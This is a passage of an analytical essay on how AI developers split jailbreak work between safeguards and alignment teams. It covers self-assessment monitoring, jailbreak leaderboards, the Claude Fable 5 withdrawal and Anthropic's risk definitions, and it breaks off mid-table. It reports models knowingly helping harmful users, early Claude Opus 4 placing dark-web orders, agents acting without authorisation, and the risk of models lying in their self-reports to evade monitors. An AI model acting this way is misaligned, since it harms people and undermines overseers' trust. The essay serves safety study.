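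A false-positive rate of 1% is low for a test but high for a service with a huge number of users. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is harmful. Out of a million conversations, self-assessment would flag about 780 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. More than nine in ten flags would be false, so staff couldn't reasonably ban anyone based on one flag.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026) that Anthropic groups the flags by organisation every night. An account with many serious flags in one day goes to the safety team. The user sees none of this, and the assessment doesn't become part of the later conversation.

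Self-assessment takes little extra computing because the model has already processed the conversation and keeps the results in memory (the KV cache). A separate classifier would have to read the whole conversation again. 凤凰网 reports that self-assessment adds less than 2% to computing, compared with nearly a quarter for some older filters.

The training had two stages. First, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full safety rules and wrote model assessments for Claude to imitate. Anthropic trained Claude only on the assessment at the end, so that it wouldn't also learn to imitate the harmful requests or the answers before it. Then came reinforcement learning in simulated conversations, with six scores:

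- whether the format was correct
- whether Claude spotted the violation
- whether it chose the right category
- whether it chose the right subcategory
- whether it correctly reported a refusal
- how close its priority rating was to the stronger model's

The method improves as models do. In a comparison of four model sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both at a 1% false-positive rate. These figures and the 78% for Fable 5 probably come from different sets of conversations. Claude could also recognise kinds of misuse it hadn't trained on. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or fraud from the training data, the share Claude caught in those areas barely fell, and for fraud it stayed above 80%. A filter trained on fixed categories would normally do poorly on misuse outside them.

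Anthropic has used the method since June, and Zhang and colleagues credit it with revealing large-scale misuse that other methods missed. According to 凤凰网, one business customer's traffic contained more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the American centre for missing and exploited children. 凤凰网 also describes a September case in which a group used Claude to automate romance and investment scams. An administrator can also tell the assessor that a customer has permission to study a particular piece of software, which is a much better test of permission than the fake tester's word. Attacks on anything else are still flagged.

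Self-assessment works poorly as a live filter. When Anthropic used it this way, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because an attacker who sees a block can immediately try something else. The method therefore mostly helps staff find people who got past the classifiers, and doesn't replace the classifiers themselves.

Self-assessment may rely on a jailbroken model to report its own jailbreak. O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a separate filter, even a weaker one, hasn't been exposed to whatever persuaded the main model. An attacker's framing could influence the model's assessment of itself. O’Shei expects companies to keep both self-assessment and separate filters.

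This objection is stronger for some jailbreaks than for others. A model that believed the forged letter would probably still believe it when assessing itself, and so would report nothing. The model that wrote that it didn't believe the fake tester has no such false belief to keep it from reporting. Yong and Bach's retrained models complied with most harmful requests but still classified nearly all of them as unsafe when asked. Self-assessment should therefore catch knowing compliance more reliably than deception, though one might expect the opposite from a tool for detecting misuse.

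The assessments could be useful to alignment researchers for the same reason. If Claude reports that a request was harmful and that it didn't refuse, the record may describe a case of knowing compliance. Each record would need checking, because Claude might have recognised the harm only when instructed to look for it, and a "potentially harmful" request may have had a safe answer. But the safeguards team is already collecting such records in large numbers. 凤凰网 reports that the assessments have also recorded cases in which Claude, working as an agent, took actions its user hadn't authorised, which can happen without a bad user.

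Zhang and colleagues build on earlier work in which language models monitor their own behaviour, some of it by people worried about misalignment. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for instance, wrote in 2025 about "untrusted monitors", AI monitors whose honesty the developer can't take for granted. Possible dishonesty is also the main limit on using self-assessment against misalignment, because a model that deceives people in its answers could also lie in its assessments. The danger would grow if Anthropic used the assessments to penalise bad answers in training, since a model could then avoid the penalty by reporting less.

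### What is public about the teams

Anthropic published self-assessment on its Safeguards Blog, but that doesn't show where all of its jailbreak research takes place. Anthropic credited the first Constitutional Classifiers, in early 2025, to a Safeguards Research Team. But 苗 (2026), in *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？*, a Chinese commentary on the big laboratories' safety staff, includes resistance to jailbreaks in the work of Anthropic's Alignment Science team. That team, led by Jan Leike, who came from OpenAI in 2024, also studies how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. If 苗 is right, Anthropic's safeguards and alignment teams have worked on jailbreaks at the same time. That would be unsurprising, because studying why jailbreaks work is a different job from running a filter for millions of customers.

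Individual researchers also work under both labels. Nicholas Carlini helped write both the 2023 paper on whether aligned models stay aligned under attack and the self-assessment work. The two cover nearly the same subject under different labels.

Google DeepMind places its AGI Safety and Alignment Team in the same division as Gemini Safety, which handles safety training for current models. The split between the two teams isn't strict, since alignment researchers have helped build product defences.

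OpenAI has changed its structure most often. It set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to work on AI smarter than people, and closed it in May 2024. It formed a smaller Mission Alignment group that September and broke it up in February 2026, moving the group's six members to other teams, according to 苗.

A larger change came in July. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice president and that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, also described one executive in charge of both. 苗 identifies the executive as Mia Glaese, previously head of alignment, and quotes the chief research officer, Mark Chen, as saying that safety staff would be involved earlier and more directly in decisions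 about models and releases.

*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* story that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them, at the end of July. Senior staff in other teams had reportedly taken over its subjects. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The *Financial Times* didn't withdraw the story. In both versions, individual leaders now handle the separate subjects, but the versions differ on whether a team still connects them.

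Under this arrangement, someone clearly has a reason to care if a jailbreak yields serious help with hacking. It's less clear who would notice that the model gives in to the same kind of story whether the request is about hacking, viruses or fraud, unless Jain or Glaese assigns someone to look for it. They are well placed to do that, since both co-wrote the deliberative alignment paper, as did Heidecke.

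Governments also have safety teams. The UK AI Security Institute, which Anthropic names among its outside testers, lists safeguards, alignment and control (keeping an AI system contained even if it is misaligned) as separate subjects in its research agenda. It has no product to defend, so it could study one jailbreak under several of these subjects without deciding which department must fix it. But it can't retrain a company's model, so it relies on the company to act on its findings.

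### Whether labels assign the work

If a published policy calls jailbreaks misuse, managers may assign them to the staff who deal with misuse. Or the teams may come first, and divide up the policy according to the jobs they already have.

OpenAI's reply to the *Financial Times* is some evidence for the first explanation. OpenAI listed research leaders for three subjects, the same three for which its 2025 framework sets capability thresholds. But it listed no leader for misuse or misalignment, so if the framework did shape the organisation, its categories of capability mattered more than its two lists of safeguards. OpenAI may also have had specialists in the three subjects before it wrote the framework.

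Anthropic's example points the other way. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the 2026 policy requires a public roadmap covering security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic already had a Safeguards team in 2025, so the roadmap's headings look much like a list of departments. Yet Anthropic's labels aren't consistent enough to be a simple copy of its structure. In describing its voluntary commitments, Anthropic lists jailbreaking next to deception and mentions "potential misuse scenarios" separately.

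Google fits neither explanation neatly. One team was working on both misuse and misalignment when Shah and colleagues published separate chapters on them in April 2025, so the chapters didn't simply copy a boundary between teams. The misuse work later spread across the company, perhaps because the label helped to assign it, or perhaps because the defences had to work inside many products.

The timing of other changes suggests that how a company organises its safety teams is only loosely connected to how its policies classify risks. OpenAI reorganised its safety staff repeatedly in 2026 while its framework kept separate lists for malicious users and misaligned models, although a revision was reportedly coming. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February, and by July misuse no longer appeared in the main headings, but the Safeguards team kept publishing defences against it.

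More likely, the kind of defence largely determines both who builds it and how they label jailbreaks. Filters and account monitoring need people who can respond to attacks every day, and who naturally describe jailbreaks as misuse. Changing how a model reasons about a request needs people with access to its training, who tend to think in terms of alignment. The label probably matters most in cases like the fake tester's, where either kind of defence would help and someone has to choose which to improve first.

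Public documents can't confirm this. They show who built a defence, but not who was given a particular jailbreak to work on, how many people worked on it or what other work they put off. The best test would be a case where a developer moved jailbreaks from one label to the other without reorganising its staff. A weaker test may soon be possible at OpenAI. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set up a process for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment, and OpenAI published six reports with it. If OpenAI puts a jailbreak through that process, outsiders could compare the investigation with how OpenAI handles an ordinary jailbreak.

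## How the label changes what is measured

A misuse test of the fake tester's jailbreak would measure how hard he had to work to get help. An alignment audit, which tests for unwanted behaviour that comes from the model itself, would measure how readily the model helped, often using little or no attack. A model can do well on one and badly on the other, so a developer that runs only one may miss a serious weakness.

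Testers are short of time, which makes it hard to run both tests. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that some testers were getting days with a new model before its release, down from weeks. Larger tests also need so much computing power that some are becoming too expensive to build.

### One set of attacks, several rates

The usual measure of jailbreaks is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden help. It doesn't show whether the model recognised the harm before helping. Suppose a company runs 1,000 attacks on a model, and the model's reasoning recognises the harm in 800 of them. The model refuses most of those 800 but helps in 30. It also helps in 10 attacks where it didn't recognise the harm, so 40 attacks succeed in total.

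| Measure (invented figures) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Successes ÷ all attacks | 40 ÷ 1,000 = 4% |
| Knowing share of successes | Knowing successes ÷ all successes | 30 ÷ 40 = 75% |
| Compliance after recognising harm | Knowing successes ÷ attacks recognised as harmful | 30 ÷ 800 = 3.75% |
| Compliance without recognising harm | Other successes ÷ attacks not recognised | 10 ÷ 200 = 5% |

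A safeguards team would compare the 4% with the previous model's figure, patch the attacks that worked, and ask how many tries an attacker gets. If each try independently has a 4% chance of success, an attacker who tries 50 times has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.96⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once. So the 4% is reassuring only if monitoring stops attackers long before they reach 50 tries.

An alignment team would start with the 75% of failures in which the model had already detected the harm, so better detection wouldn't have helped. To fix those 30 cases, the team would need to train the model to act on what it recognises. The other 10 require a model that is harder to fool, or a check outside the chat. A company that saw only the 4% might make the model more suspicious of everyone without fixing most of the failures.

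The model helped in only 3.75% of the attacks it recognised as harmful, which is less often than when it recognised no harm. These cases make up 75% of the successful attacks only because the model recognised most of the attacks. This fits the result from Luo and colleagues described earlier, in which the disguised requests that succeeded tended to have lower harm scores than those that failed.

If the company then added a filter that stopped 36 of the 40 successes, regardless of what the model recognised, the attack success rate would fall to 0.4%. The safeguards team could fairly call that a big improvement, but the model would be just as willing to help as before. It would still have helped knowingly in about three of the four remaining successes.

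### The price of a reliable jailbreak

FAR.AI's leaderboard is almost purely a misuse test, since its main result is a price. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) prepared 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. They combined 67 known jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks. A program picked 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.

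Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers eliminated attacks in stages. Each attack was first tried on eight requests in an area. If it worked on at least half, it was tried on 24 more, and if it again worked on at least half, it was tried on all 72. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 counted as universal. That percentage is a share of the requests in one area, calculated separately for each attack. A model could therefore resist nearly all of the 1,500 attacks and still have a universal jailbreak, because an attacker needs only one that works.

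| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert's choice | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The $58 is an average: what the random search cost, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. That isn't quite what an attacker would pay, because many of the 63 may be variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, which is roughly:

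cost ≈ price per attempt × attacks tried before one works × attempts per attack

They adjusted it for near-duplicates and assumed that the attacker screens attacks cheaply before testing any of them thoroughly. By this estimate, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the area, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These ranges exclude biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. Every assumption they tried put the models in the same order, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any particular price.

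FAR.AI didn't break Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the $14,000 is a calculated minimum. FAR.AI is 95% confident that, if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker using its method would have to spend at least that much to find it. The method leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which Timm and colleagues say can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. A patient attacker who used them might therefore find a jailbreak for less.

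*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) measures effort in hours. Davies's team at the UK AI Security Institute jailbroke every leading model it tested, but needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse and ten minutes to get other harmful content. Over six months, the time needed for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours. Hours are a better guide to what a skilled person can do, and dollars to what an automated search can do, but neither measure depends on what the model recognised.

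Timm and colleagues ran two checks that come close to an alignment question. In the first, they sent each request ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 360 requests at least once, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Fable 5 answered none. But filters blocked every request to Fable before the model could reply, so we can't tell whether the model would have helped. Google's filters blocked none of the cyber requests to Gemini, so the refusals of those requests came from the model.

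Second, they asked each model to label the requests as harmful or harmless. Only one of the four models' 1,440 labels was "harmless". But they counted a blocked or refused question as a "harmful" label, so Fable's perfect score may also be due to its filters. Gemini's and Grok's labels in the cyber area are better evidence, because filters didn't block those requests in the first check and both models had universal jailbreaks in that area.

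Gemini and Grok labelled the plain requests, but the successful attacks used disguised ones, which the models may not have recognised. The labels therefore don't show that the models knowingly complied. FAR.AI could test whether they did by asking them the same question about the disguised requests that worked.

A strong filter also makes it harder for outsiders to audit a model's alignment. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Those refusals and handoffs are results for someone testing the product against misuse, but they keep an alignment auditor from measuring how the underlying model behaves on those prompts.

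### Safety before and after an attack

The MLCommons benchmark measures ordinary safety separately from resistance to jailbreaks. Maple and colleagues calculated three figures:

- **Baseline unsafe rate:** unsafe answers to plain requests ÷ all answers to plain requests
- **Attack success rate:** unsafe answers to disguised requests ÷ all answers to disguised requests
- **Resilience Gap:** attack success rate − baseline unsafe rate

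The overall gap between the averages given earlier was 7.57 percentage points. The systems also gave many unsafe answers to plain requests, so without that baseline a reader might blame jailbreaks for every unsafe answer under attack.

The difference matters most when comparing kinds of harm. Under attack, the unsafe rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime and from 3.65% to 17.85% for indiscriminate weapons, but fell from 20.31% to 17.67% for sexual content. Although the rates under attack are nearly equal, the harms require different work. Violent crime is mainly a problem of resistance to attackers, while the systems produced unsafe sexual content even without an attack. The baseline rate is closer to what an alignment audit measures, since nobody has tried to trick the model.

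Maple and colleagues suggest that the attacks worked because the systems no longer recognised the disguised requests. If so, the failures should be classed only as misuse. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. The benchmark records only answers, so a system that recognised the request and helped anyway would have produced the same figures.

All of these rates also depend on the judge, usually another AI model, that decides which answers are unsafe. Compared with human labels, the MLCommons judge missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Those error rates can't hold across the whole benchmark, because a judge that flagged 37.9% of safe answers would report an unsafe rate of 37.9% even if every answer were safe, and MLCommons measured only about half that rate under attack. The answers that people labelled were probably harder to judge than most.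 Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise, and comparisons between systems are somewhat more reliable.

FAR.AI's judge erred in the other direction, missing 23.6% of successful attacks and wrongly flagging 2.3% of failed ones, so the leaderboard probably undercounts jailbreaks. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on the same answers. On one collection, the best judge agreed with people 95.2% of the time. Another agreed 85.5% of the time, but more than a third of the answers it counted as successful jailbreaks were failures according to the human labels.

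The choice of attack can matter even more. In *aiXamine* (2026), a broad test of model safety, Grok 4 scored about 97 out of 100 for resisting one set of known jailbreaks and 23 for resisting an attack that adapts to the model's replies. A reported attack success rate of 4% therefore means very little without the attacks and the judge used to measure it.

### Willingness to help

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their alignment tests on each other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*. The tests used simulated situations with some safeguards switched off, according to a summary of *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. The results are therefore a better guide to the models themselves than to what a customer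 could have obtained from the products.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI found a seriously misaligned model. But Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with misuse more readily than o3 did, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic judged o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4.

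OpenAI's half of its joint safety tests with Anthropic included jailbreaks, even though the tests were about alignment. ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025) quotes OpenAI as being "primarily interested in understanding model propensities for harmful action". The reasoning models, including o3, o4-mini and both Claude models, resisted jailbreaks, while GPT-4.1 was more susceptible.

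o4-mini did well on jailbreak tests but badly on tests of cooperation with misuse. A developer that had tested it only for jailbreaks would have had little reason to worry. The comparison is rough because the companies designed their tests separately, so some of the difference may come from the tests. The models are also old now. Still, a misuse test and an alignment test gave different impressions of the same model.

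Anthropic released its auditing tool, Petri, that October. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reports that Anthropic had already used it on its own models and in the work with OpenAI. A researcher writes a short instruction for a scenario, and an "auditor" model runs the scenario with the model under test over several turns, playing the user and simulating any tools. A "judge" model then scores the transcript. In the first published trial, Anthropic ran 111 of these instructions on 14 models and found deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with human misuse, among other behaviours. Anthropic says Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every new Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

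For Claude Mythos Preview, the model before Mythos 5, the audit covered 362 scenarios. According to *Petri*, a page of notes on the tool, three models from different companies scored each transcript: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Using judges from rival companies should reduce the risk that a Claude model scores another Claude model too leniently. The reported scores are averages over all investigations and judges, and lower is better.

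That denominator can make cooperation with misuse look rare even when the model often helps harmful users. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a user asks for something harmful in 40 of 362 scenarios, and the model helps in 10 of them. If the judges score each scenario as 1 for cooperation and 0 otherwise, the average over all scenarios is 2.8%, although the model helped a quarter of the harmful users. Adding scenarios about other behaviours would lower the average further without any change in the model. To compare cooperation with misuse across models, a reader needs to know how many scenarios included a harmful request.

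Neither an audit score nor an attack success rate estimates how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. Auditors deliberately look for misbehavior. Anthropic (2026), for example, described the results of its summer 2026 tests of models from six developers as what it found when it actively looked for misalignment under controlled conditions. Attack success rates come from deliberate attacks, which most users don't attempt.

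The two kinds of test overlap in one case. If a model helps the first time a user asks plainly, the jailbreak takes almost no effort, and both tests should find the failure. When filters hide a model's tendency to comply, an audit can find that tendency only if the developer tests the model without the filters, which outsiders usually can't do.

### The Claude Fable 5 episode

In June 2026 a single reported jailbreak led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's two newest models for almost three weeks. The argument that followed was almost entirely about misuse.

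Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable had stronger filters and was open to the public, while only a small group of trusted partners could use Mythos for defensive security work. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged Fable's filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model. Within days, Amazon and another cybersecurity researcher claimed to have bypassed them, CyberScoop reported. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

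Government officials spent hours on the morning of Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without explaining it. A letter that evening put the models under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it shut off access for everyone. In ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), the company called the order a "misunderstanding" and objected that the order didn't specify the security concerns.

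The administration blamed Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to the president, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reported that a senior official had accused the company of "recklessness". Even if the order was vague, Anthropic evidently knew about Amazon's findings, because it had brought in an outside security researcher, Katie Moussouris, to assess them. The two sides probably disagreed more about how much the jailbreak mattered than about what it had done.

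Fortune reported that Anthropic called the bypass fairly simple and argued that other available models could do the same things, while officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. Many security experts sided with Anthropic. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Alex Stamos, who had talked to technical staff involved, said the findings didn't appear unique to Anthropic's models. An open letter quoted by Fortune disputed the claim that Fable gave attackers a unique advantage, because AI had been finding bugs and writing working exploits since the previous year.

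Anthropic later tested whether other models could do the same work. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. This is good evidence that other models could give the help described in Amazon's report. It's weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked, which would be the concern for a government thinking about foreign attackers. Anthropic answered that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos and gave access only to routine defensive work, which Fable's filters blocked as a precaution.

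The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned to the public the next day with a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't cover other cyber jailbreaks. The filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*), but Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. FAR.AI tested Fable about two weeks later, so its result presumably includes the new filter.

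The episode seems to have pushed Anthropic further towards work on misuse. In the month before launch, it had already doubled the number of people working on Fable's cyber safeguards by moving staff from various teams. Afterwards it announced a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock, and further teams and computing power for joint security work with the government. Anthropic hasn't disclosed which teams gave up staff, so outsiders can't tell whether alignment work lost any. In August, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) called for a safe way to report jailbreaks to every developer, modelled on how the software industry handles security flaws.

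Anthropic also began drafting the severity scale mentioned earlier, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposal scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker models
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works for
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn it into an attack
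- **Discoverability:** how easily someone else could obtain it

This scale would have helped in June, because the two sides were arguing mostly about its first criterion. But none of the four criteria covers whether the model recognised the harm. A jailbreak that tricked the model into missing the harm could get the same score as one where the model recognised it and complied anyway, and developers would then give both the same priority.

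Anthropic's account of the episode also doesn't discuss whether Fable recognised that it was doing something it shouldn't. That omission may be justified, because if the work was routine and defensive, there was little harm to recognise. The same underlying model was also supposed to do this kind of work for Mythos's users, and Fable differed largely in its filters, so the model may have had no reason to think that Anthropic would object.

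If the officials were right about the danger, however, the question should have mattered to them, because a model that knowingly gives dangerous help would do the same in Mythos, where there are fewer filters to stop it. The transcripts behind Amazon's report would have been a natural place to start.

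## Whether knowing compliance falls between the teams

Knowing compliance could go uninvestigated even at a developer whose safeguards and alignment teams both do their jobs well. Take the model that wrote that it didn't believe the fake tester and then helped him. Its failure could drop out of sight like this:

1. The safeguards team concentrates on severe harms such as biological weapons, so it may never test a story like his.
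2. If it does test one, it counts the help that reaches the user. A filter stops the answer, the team records a success, and nobody reads the model's reasoning.
3. The alignment team looks for harm that starts with the model. This harm started with a user, so the team leaves it to the safeguards team.
4. The model keeps its tendency to help, and the developer carries that tendency into another product or a later model, perhaps one without the filter.

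These steps are inferred from what the teams publish about their work. Either team could close the gap alone. The safeguards team could read the reasoning behind blocked answers, or the alignment team could study harm that users ask for.

The third step has some published support. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) says that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had so far come into force mainly to address "high-stakes human misuse", which it distinguishes from misalignment risks that begin with the model's own behaviour. The fake tester's break-in is human misuse but not high-stakes, and the model didn't begin it, so a strict reader would leave it out of both categories. But this wording describes what the policy covers and isn't an instruction to staff to ignore other cases. Researchers on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog have since included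 "assisting users to commit fraud" among alignment failures, alongside models covertly changing code.

The number of cases that neither team investigates depends on how much the two teams' choices overlap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's tests produce 100 cases of knowing compliance in a year, and that the safeguards team investigates 60 and the alignment team 20. If the alignment team picks its cases at random, the safeguards team will also have investigated about 12 of them, leaving about 32 cases uninvestigated. If both teams start with the most severe cases, all 20 overlap and 40 go uninvestigated. If the alignment team picks only from cases the safeguards team left, 20 go uninvestigated. Both teams have good reasons to start with the most severe cases, so the overlap is probably large.

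### The most exposed cases

Harms below a capability threshold are the obvious candidates, since neither team's framework requires work on them. Ordinary fraud and small break-ins belong here.

Harmful instructions from a business customer, or operator, are easier to overlook. The operator writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any user types anything. These instructions outrank a user's. A tester who only plays a hostile user in a chat window won't find out what the model does when an operator uses the system prompt to request something criminal. If the model complies, an alignment researcher might see that as obedience to the operator, which Anthropic mostly wants.

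Long tasks done with tools spread the harm over many small actions, each of which may look harmless to a filter. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes a February 2026 finding that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were unusually easy to misuse in new tests where they operated a computer through its graphical interface. Some instances involved "knowingly supporting, in small ways, efforts toward chemical weapon development" and other serious crimes. These were tests and the help was small, so NDTV's headline overstates the finding. But "knowingly" is Anthropic's own word, which makes this better evidence of knowing compliance than most published jailbreak results.

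The finding comes from Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, which is about whether the model might undermine its developer. Anthropic therefore didn't leave harm that users request entirely to its misuse reports. But Opus 4.5 had already been released when the new tests exposed the weakness, so the earlier tests had either missed it or not covered it.

The last area at risk is internal use, where developers often switch filters off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters didn't run on these chats for eleven months. Contractors are much less likely than strangers to want a weapon, and the article doesn't suggest that any did. But if a contractor had asked for help making one, the model's willingness to refuse would have mattered far more than it does in a public product.

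### The Claude Opus 4 case

The closest documented case to the gap comes from Anthropic's tests of early versions of Claude Opus 4, a model it released in May 2025. Anthropic reported in the system card that these versions often followed system prompts containing instructions to behave harmfully, even in extreme cases. When told to act as a shopping assistant for the dark web, they placed orders for black-market fentanyl and stolen identity information, and tried at length to find weapons-grade nuclear material. Willison, who pointed readers to the transcripts, noted that the dark web was simulated. The version of the model in those transcripts was never released.

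Anthropic found the problem during its alignment assessment. While investigating, staff discovered they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. They didn't think the omission was the sole cause, and fixing the problem took several kinds of changes to the model's alignment training.

This case supports the worry about a gap in one respect. Refusal training is a safeguard, and a large part of it was missing for a whole class of requests, but no one noticed until the model was already misbehaving. The assessment that caught the problem was Anthropic's first broad alignment assessment of a model, according to its launch announcement. If the same dataset had gone missing a year earlier, there would have been no such assessment to catch it, though ordinary red-teaming might have.

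However, alignment auditors caught this behavior before release and didn't dismiss it as misuse just because a customer had asked for the harm. They traced the cause and changed the training, as a company with no gap between its teams would. The case is also an imperfect example of a jailbreak, since the early versions of the model hadn't been given the training meant to make them refuse.

The system card describes what the models did but not whether they recognised the requests as harmful, though it's hard to believe they didn't when asked for weapons-grade nuclear material.

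The case shows that a safeguard can fail unnoticed where a gap between the teams would occur, and that an alignment team can compensate for the failure. It doesn't show which team was responsible for the missing dataset.

### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is a useful test case for where knowing compliance belongs, because it defines misalignment with unusual care and also covers a kind of misuse. Its three main threat models are misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

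The definition, quoted by thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, treats misalignment as a property of one computation in one context, and not of the whole model. A computation is misaligned if it meets two conditions:

- A reasonable person who fully understood the situation would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with the model's constitution.
- It influences the model's output, or plausibly could.

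The fake tester's model meets both conditions. It moved from "this claim isn't credible" to helping with a probable crime, and that step shaped its answer. The definition doesn't include the user's intentions, so his bad faith doesn't excuse the model. It also doesn't matter that the model had no plan of its own. By contrast, the model that believed the forged letter made an honest mistake, and thezvi reports that the definition excludes honest mistakes.

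However, Anthropic's risk estimate counts misalignment only if it could contribute to one of eight pathways to catastrophe. These include a model undermining safety research, planting backdoors in code, poisoning the training data of future models, escaping with its own weights, and interfering with decisions in major governments. Helping a man get into one firm's network doesn't contribute to any of them.

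Anthropic then divides the risk into three types of misalignment and estimates each as a product:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

The first type is known misalignment, which Anthropic has reason to think exists. The others are unknown and severe, either pervasive (appearing across a broad range of inputs) or context-dependent (appearing in conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss). If a model gives in only to a particular excuse, its misalignment is context-dependent. Once staff find the excuse, the misalignment becomes known, and Anthropic argues that known misalignment has low expected harm. thezvi accepts this for catastrophes but points out that the argument leaves out a lot of smaller harm.

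Anthropic argues that the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment is low, though it is less confident of this than it is in ruling out pervasive misalignment. It also argues that staff would probably prevent a catastrophe. thezvi doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind, since it could appear when the model is confident that nobody is testing it. Jailbreaks give a more ordinary reason for doubt, because attackers search for the narrow conditions that testers missed, and a failure that would be rare by chance can become common once someone finds how to trigger it.

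Anthropic also considers misalignment that someone engineers on purpose, for example by poisoning training data. It probably didn't mean to include jailbreaks, though a literal reader might include them because jailbreakers also act on purpose. Anthropic argues that this risk is low mostly because hidden backdoors are hard to insert and few people would have a motive. That argument doesn't fit jailbreakers, who have plenty of motive and don't need access to training.

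The table applies these definitions to four cases. The entries are inferences, since Anthropic doesn't sort the cases this way.

| Case | Misalignment estimate | Chemical and biological weapons estimate |
|---|---|---|
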